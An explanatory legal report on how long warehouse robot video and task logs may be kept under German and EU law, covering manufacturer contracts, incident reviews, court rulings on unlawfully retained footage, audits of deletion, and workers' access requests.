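Short retention periods can hurt workers too. A picker accused in week five can no longer show that the robots were late in week one if that data has been deleted. The employer should therefore not base a complaint on robot data older than the normal retention period, and anyone involved in a dispute should be able to stop the deletion of a particular record.

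### When accidents and legal duties lengthen a period

Suppose robot 7 hits a picker's ankle in March 2027. In Germany, an injury claim usually expires three years after the end of the year in which the injured person learned of the injury and who was responsible, so the picker could sue the robot's manufacturer until the end of 2030. This justifies keeping the clip, a few minutes of the log and a note of the software version until the claim is settled or expires, but not every other clip from that month. The system should therefore copy the relevant files into a case folder and continue its normal deletion.

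Product liability gives manufacturers a reason to keep more data. The EU's new rules, which cover products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, let courts order companies to disclose evidence and generally allow claims for ten years after a product goes on sale. A manufacturer defending itself in year nine needs design files, test results and software versions, but video of uninjured pickers would rarely help it.

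The mere possibility of a dispute is a weak reason to keep recordings of everyone, though some employers may want a general archive in case of a lawsuit. Article 17 of the GDPR lets a company refuse to erase data that it needs for legal claims, but the EU Court of Justice held in June 2026 that this exception is not a legal basis for processing, according to ACA-Europe's *Monthly Case Law Digest June 2026* (2026). The employer still needs a basis under Article 6.

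Legal duties to keep records are often narrower than they first appear. German accident insurance rules require employers to document every first-aid treatment and keep the record for five years, but a written entry is enough. The AI Act will require companies that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. This probably won't affect the warehouse's fleet software unless the employer adds ratings of workers. In that case, the employer would have to keep the rating system's logs for at least that long from December 2027, but the logs need not include camera images.

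### What the manufacturer has to agree to

The employer's retention schedule fails if the manufacturer keeps its own copies of the data. A data processing agreement under the GDPR and a data licence under the Data Act usually govern the manufacturer's use of data. CMS advises making them consistent, since both describe the same flow of data. An agreement that forbids the manufacturer to use personal data for its own purposes gives little protection if the licence lets it use all "operational data" to improve its products. The task log would count as operational data, so the licence should expressly exclude records of workers' stops.

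The contract should require someone at the warehouse to open each remote viewing session, and sessions should end automatically. The manufacturer should name the staff who may take part, forbid screenshots, and give the employer a record of who watched, when and why. These rules slow down support. If a robot blocks an emergency exit at three in the morning, nobody may be there to open a session, so the contract can allow emergency access that the employer reviews the next day.

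Use of the data to train models should be off unless the employer has checked the change of purpose and approved it in a separate document. The approval should specify the data, the manufacturer's own legal basis and any labelling company that would receive images.

A promise of "EU hosting" covers only where the files are stored. The contract should list every subcontractor and every country from which staff can access the data. Under the GDPR, a processor that has general permission to use subcontractors must tell the employer about planned changes to them so that the employer can object.

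Software updates need advance notice that lists any new sensor function, data field, report or recipient. New functions should be off by default. The employer should be able to postpone them without delaying security patches, because a robot with a known security flaw is also a privacy risk. Manufacturers may refuse to maintain a separate version for each customer, but a setting that keeps a new report off costs them much less.

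At the end of a lease, the robot may go to another warehouse with its disk still inside. The employer should first export the evidence for open cases. The manufacturer should then erase the robot's disk, the cloud copies and its subcontractors' copies, and confirm this in writing with the robot's serial number. When a processor's work ends, the GDPR lets the employer choose whether the data is returned or deleted. That rule doesn't cover data the manufacturer holds as a controller for its own purposes, so the contract needs a separate clause for that data. If the employer can't decrypt the robot's logs, as with Stretch, it also needs the right to have an outside expert check the erasure.

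A small company may not be able to negotiate all this. It can still compare standard contracts before choosing a robot, and it may prefer a model that works without the manufacturer's cloud.

### After an incident

In the accident with robot 7, the supervisor says that the picker stepped into the robot's path while looking at her phone. She says that the robot turned without slowing down. The employer could proceed as follows:

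1. Anyone involved, including the picker, can ask the safety officer to lock the clip. This stops its deletion but doesn't let anyone watch it.
2. Whoever wants to watch it files a short request that states the event, the question, the minutes needed, and why witnesses or the robot's stop signal can't settle the matter.
3. The site manager and a works council member decide on the request, with advice from the data protection officer.
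4. The safety officer and the works council member watch the clip together. The picker can see it before she responds to any accusation, and can bring a colleague. The supervisor does not attend because he is a witness.
5. The viewers write down what the clip shows about the question, blur other people in any copy they pass on, and set a date for deletion.

Much of this follows the advice in *CJEU on the GDPR in Court Proceedings* (2026), by the German law firm Heuking. It recommends recording the reason for an investigation, the less intrusive options considered, who has access and how irrelevant content is handled. It also recommends having two people check each step. The article does not recommend including the worker in the viewing, but a good reason to include her is that she may notice something the others miss, such as a pallet that hid the robot from her.

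German law requires documented facts to support a suspicion of crime. Inviting the suspected worker to the first viewing of the clip could spoil the investigation, so the worker would see it later, before the disciplinary hearing.

#### Unrelated conduct

The clip might also show a second picker texting behind the robot. The viewers should leave this out of their report and take no action. Otherwise, every minor collision would turn into an inspection of whoever stood nearby, and workers would have a reason not to report near misses. Some managers will find this rule artificial, since they can't forget what they saw. The procedure can make exceptions for immediate danger and for a short list of serious intentional offences, such as theft and assault.

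An employer's promise to ignore everything its data reveals would probably not be binding. In *2 AZR 297/22* (2023), Germany's Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) left open whether an employer can make a binding promise to a works council not to use such information, but pointed out that nobody can waive in advance the right to dismiss someone without notice for a grave reason. A promise to ignore minor misconduct such as texting is therefore safer than one that covers theft.

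Images of injuries need particular care. The Bundesarbeitsgericht held in *8 AZR 225/23* (2024) that an employer processes health data when it has a detective follow a worker suspected of faking an illness and record the worker's visible state of health. By analogy, a manager who searches robot clips to see whether a picker on light duties is really limping would also be processing health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly than other personal data.

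If the footage proves nothing, the suspicion should not stay in the worker's file. In June 2026 the EU Court considered the case of a Bulgarian police officer whose file recorded that he had been a suspect in a robbery, although nobody had charged him. According to ACA-Europe's digest, the court accepted that a legal obligation could justify keeping the entry if the obligation was clear, foreseeable and proportionate. A warehouse has no comparable duty to keep unproven suspicions about its pickers.

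#### Clearing a worker

Robot data can support a worker's account as well as an accusation. The clip may show that the picker had her phone in her pocket, and the log may show that the robot was still moving at full speed when it hit her. An employer that looks for evidence against a worker should search just as carefully for evidence in the worker's favour.

Article 18 of the GDPR lets a worker require the employer to keep data that the employer no longer needs but the worker needs for a legal claim. The worker has to ask before the deletion date, so the notice to staff should explain this right and state the 14-day limit.

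A clip can also mislead. It shows only what the camera faced and starts a few seconds before the impact, so it may miss the colleague who called the picker's name. The employer should not count a missing or inconclusive clip against the picker.

### Using footage the employer should have deleted

If an employer in Germany keeps a clip for a year by mistake and then finds that it shows a worker stealing stock, the employer could probably still use it in court.

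The leading judgment is the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *2 AZR 296/22* (2023), the factory gate case in which the court also ruled that works agreements cannot exclude evidence. A foundry dismissed an employee in October 2019 for allegedly leaving before a paid overtime shift 16 months earlier. After an anonymous tip, the company had checked video from a clearly marked camera at the gate. The employee objected that the company had promised on signs there to keep recordings for only 96 hours, according to *Germany / Federal Labour Court / 2 AZR 296/22*, a summary by the EU's fundamental rights agency.

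The regional court had ruled for the employees. In a parallel case, it held that workers could rely on the 96-hour promise, according to the headnotes printed in Betriebs-Berater (2022). The court also held that gate cameras were generally neither suitable nor necessary for checking working hours, and that it was normally disproportionate to look for the first time at footage more than a year old. A worker could also rely on a works agreement in which the employer promised not to analyse card-reader data by person, according to another headnote in Betriebs-Berater (2022).

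The Federal Labour Court disagreed. It held that if an openly installed camera records a deliberate breach of duty, a court may normally use the video even if the employer violated data protection law. The employee knew about the camera. In the court's view, the right to privacy does not exist solely to help people escape responsibility for intentional wrongdoing. Keeping the video for a long time did not by itself make the intrusion serious enough to exclude the video.

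The court said footage might still be excluded if the surveillance, though open, seriously violates personality rights, for example in toilets or changing rooms, or if it is constant and leaves workers nowhere to retreat. An employer that introduces clearly irrelevant footage as evidence may owe the worker damages.

The Federal Labour Court did not decide whether the dismissal was valid and sent the case back to the regional court. The Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear a complaint in February 2024, and the regional court ruled again that August.

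#### Later rulings

The EU Court reached a similar result on evidence in the June 2026 case mentioned above, *NTH Haustechnik*. A heating company had used a former employee's password to open her private eBay account and found that she had sold goods it considered its own. The Court held that the GDPR does not stop a national court from using evidence that a party obtained unlawfully. Admissibility depends on national law, so another country may have stricter rules.

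datenrecht.ch, a Swiss site on data law, notes that this contradicts the German court's reading of Article 17 as a legal basis. The German result probably survives, because the Federal Labour Court had also relied on Article 6 in case its first argument failed. The EU Court added that judges must check whether the data are limited to what is necessary before disclosing them to the parties or anyone else. A worker generally can't object to a clip on the ground that it violates a colleague's privacy, although the judge still has to protect that colleague's data.

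A short retention period does not excuse constant filming. In May 2025 the regional labour court in Hamm awarded a steel worker €15,000 for unlawful video surveillance. heise online's *Employee receives 15,000 Euro compensation for permanent video surveillance* reports that the surveillance lasted almost two years, with 34 cameras recording the production hall, a warehouse and offices around the clock. Heuking's *Compensation for permanent unlawful surveillance in the workplace* (2025) reports that the company had put up signs and stored the video for only 48 hours.

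In 2024, the labour court in Nordhausen held that deliberate filming without cause can justify an employee quitting without notice, according to HÄRTING, another law firm. The case concerned a hair salon whose checkout camera sent images and sound to the employer's phone.

#### Should courts exclude such footage?

The best argument for excluding evidence that an employer promised to delete is that the promise means little if breaking it helps the employer win. A company that keeps everything may find something useful a year later that it would have lost by deleting on time. Damages and fines are meant to prevent this, but they are unpredictable. The worker in the Workday case received €200, compared with €15,000 in the Hamm case.

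However, exclusion could force a judge to accept an account that the video disproves. Workers would also suffer if they could not use an employer's unlawfully stored clip to show that a robot had injured them. The European Court of Human Rights has also been reluctant to find that such evidence makes a trial unfair. JUSLINE's *Bsw. 1874/13* (2019) reports that the court unanimously found the trial fair in the Spanish supermarket case.

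The arguments for using footage are stronger for serious, deliberate misconduct in front of a visible camera than for minor misconduct or slow work, which the 2023 judgment did not cover. The judgment also applies to robots only by analogy, and one difference favours workers. The gate camera filmed people briefly as they walked past, whereas a picking-assist robot stands beside the same picker 240 times a day. A fleet that stored all its video would come much closer to the kind of constant surveillance in which the court thought footage could be excluded.

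Deletion on time avoids the dispute altogether, but only if someone checks that it happens.

### Auditing the limits

Someone who does not run the fleet should carry out the audit, with a works council member present. The first two tests can be quarterly, and a layout change or software update should trigger the relevant test immediately.

| Test | Sign of failure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Try to name the worker behind each of 20 stops in a supposedly anonymous log | The auditor can name even one person with confidence | Treat the log as personal data; remove logins, use less precise times, restrict access to rosters |
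| Compare access records with approved requests | A viewing without a request, a shared account, an unexplained export | Withdraw access, delete copies, tell the worker and the works council |
| Record where the robots' network traffic goes for a week | An unknown recipient, or an upload much larger than usual | Block the connection if the robot stays safe, and demand an explanation from the manufacturer |
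| Walk the robot's route after a layout change and trigger test events | A saved image of a break area, or a detour through a forbidden zone | Redraw the zones, reset saved routes, delete the images |
| Compare settings, data fields and reports before and after an update | A new field or report, or a privacy setting back at its default | Switch it off, assess it, and get any consent required |
| Save a test clip and look for it on day 15 | The clip still exists anywhere, including in a backup | Repair the deletion process and search for other old files |

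In the first test, the auditor gets the log and whatever rosters and plans an ordinary manager can open. With eight people in zone C, random guessing would be right in about 2.5 of 20 cases, and in seven or more less than 1% of the time. A log can fail even with a low score, because if seven workers are unrecognisable and the eighth is the only one who works late, the log still identifies that person.

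Access logs can reveal problems that nobody has reported. At Passo Corese, inspectors from the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali found the four "BATHROOM" cameras by reading the access logs. They also learned of the security guard's case from the reasons recorded there. An auditor should open a test clip and check that the log records the access, because an empty log may mean only that logging is off. The employer should also record when it switches on each function. Amazon could not tell the inspectors exactly when it had started using the platform that stored managers' notes.

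Network traffic is usually encrypted, but its volume can suggest whether a robot is sending video. A 30-second clip from one camera at 5 megabits per second takes up about 19 MB, as much as the Unitree G1 humanoid's telemetry would send in roughly 15 hours at the measured rate. A task log is harder to spot. At 100 bytes per stop, one worker's 240 stops take up only 24 kB, which would be easy to miss among ordinary status messages, so the auditor also needs the manufacturer's description of those messages. The auditor should also check whether the robot has a mobile data connection that bypasses the warehouse network.

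The route test is the easiest to forget, because the people who move a vending machine seldom think about robots. Adding a line about robot zones to the layout-change form is an easy way to remind them.

### How workers can request their own data

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, workers can ask for a copy of their personal data without giving a reason. To make the request useful, a worker can give the dates, shifts, zones and their scanner login, and ask for the stops at which they confirmed picks, any clips showing them, and any figures computed from these records. The worker should also ask who received the data and ask the employer not to delete anything in the meantime.

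Workers can also ask when and why someone consulted their data. The EU Court of Justice recognised people's right to this information in 2023, in a case about a Finnish bank (C-579/21). They usually cannot find out which employee consulted the data.

The first obstacle is time, because the warehouse deletes task logs after 14 days, while the employer normally has a month to respond to an access request and can take two more if the request is complex. ADVANT Beiten's *Privacy Ticker October 2025* (2025) also lists a ruling by the administrative court in Düsseldorf that companies need not fulfil access requests within one month. The warehouse should therefore lock the relevant records on the day a request arrives.

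The employer then has to find the worker in the data. If the robot log contains no logins, this requires the same matching of rosters, scanners and timestamps that makes the log a privacy risk. An employer that can't identify the worker may say so, but the worker can then supply details that help to identify them. The employer's claim would be hard to accept if it had already used the same log to question the worker about a long gap.

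Clips often show other people, whose faces the employer may have to blur. Full sensor logs can only be read with special software, but the GDPR requires employers to answer access requests in an intelligible form. If the manufacturer holds encrypted logs on the employer's behalf, the employer has to get the data from the manufacturer, which is another reason for the contract to require the manufacturer to help by a set deadline.

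Employers may also call an access request abusive. In March 2026 the EU Court allowed companies to refuse a request made solely to obtain compensation for an alleged data protection breach, according to Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of ‘abusive’ request for access*. A picker who wants to check an idle-time figure has a different purpose, and may avoid a dispute by stating it.

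A worker who wants compensation may first need the robots' position data. The Landesarbeitsgericht Nürnberg's *2 Sa 2/14* (2014) requires anyone suing over unlawful video surveillance to state where the cameras were, and when and for how long they had the person in view. A worker can do this for a ceiling camera, but if the same rule applies to robots, a picker would have to reconstruct the movements of 20 robots from logs that the employer may already have deleted for good reasons. The employer and works council can make this easier by keeping dated copies of the robots' planned routes, zones and camera settings, which contain no data about workers.
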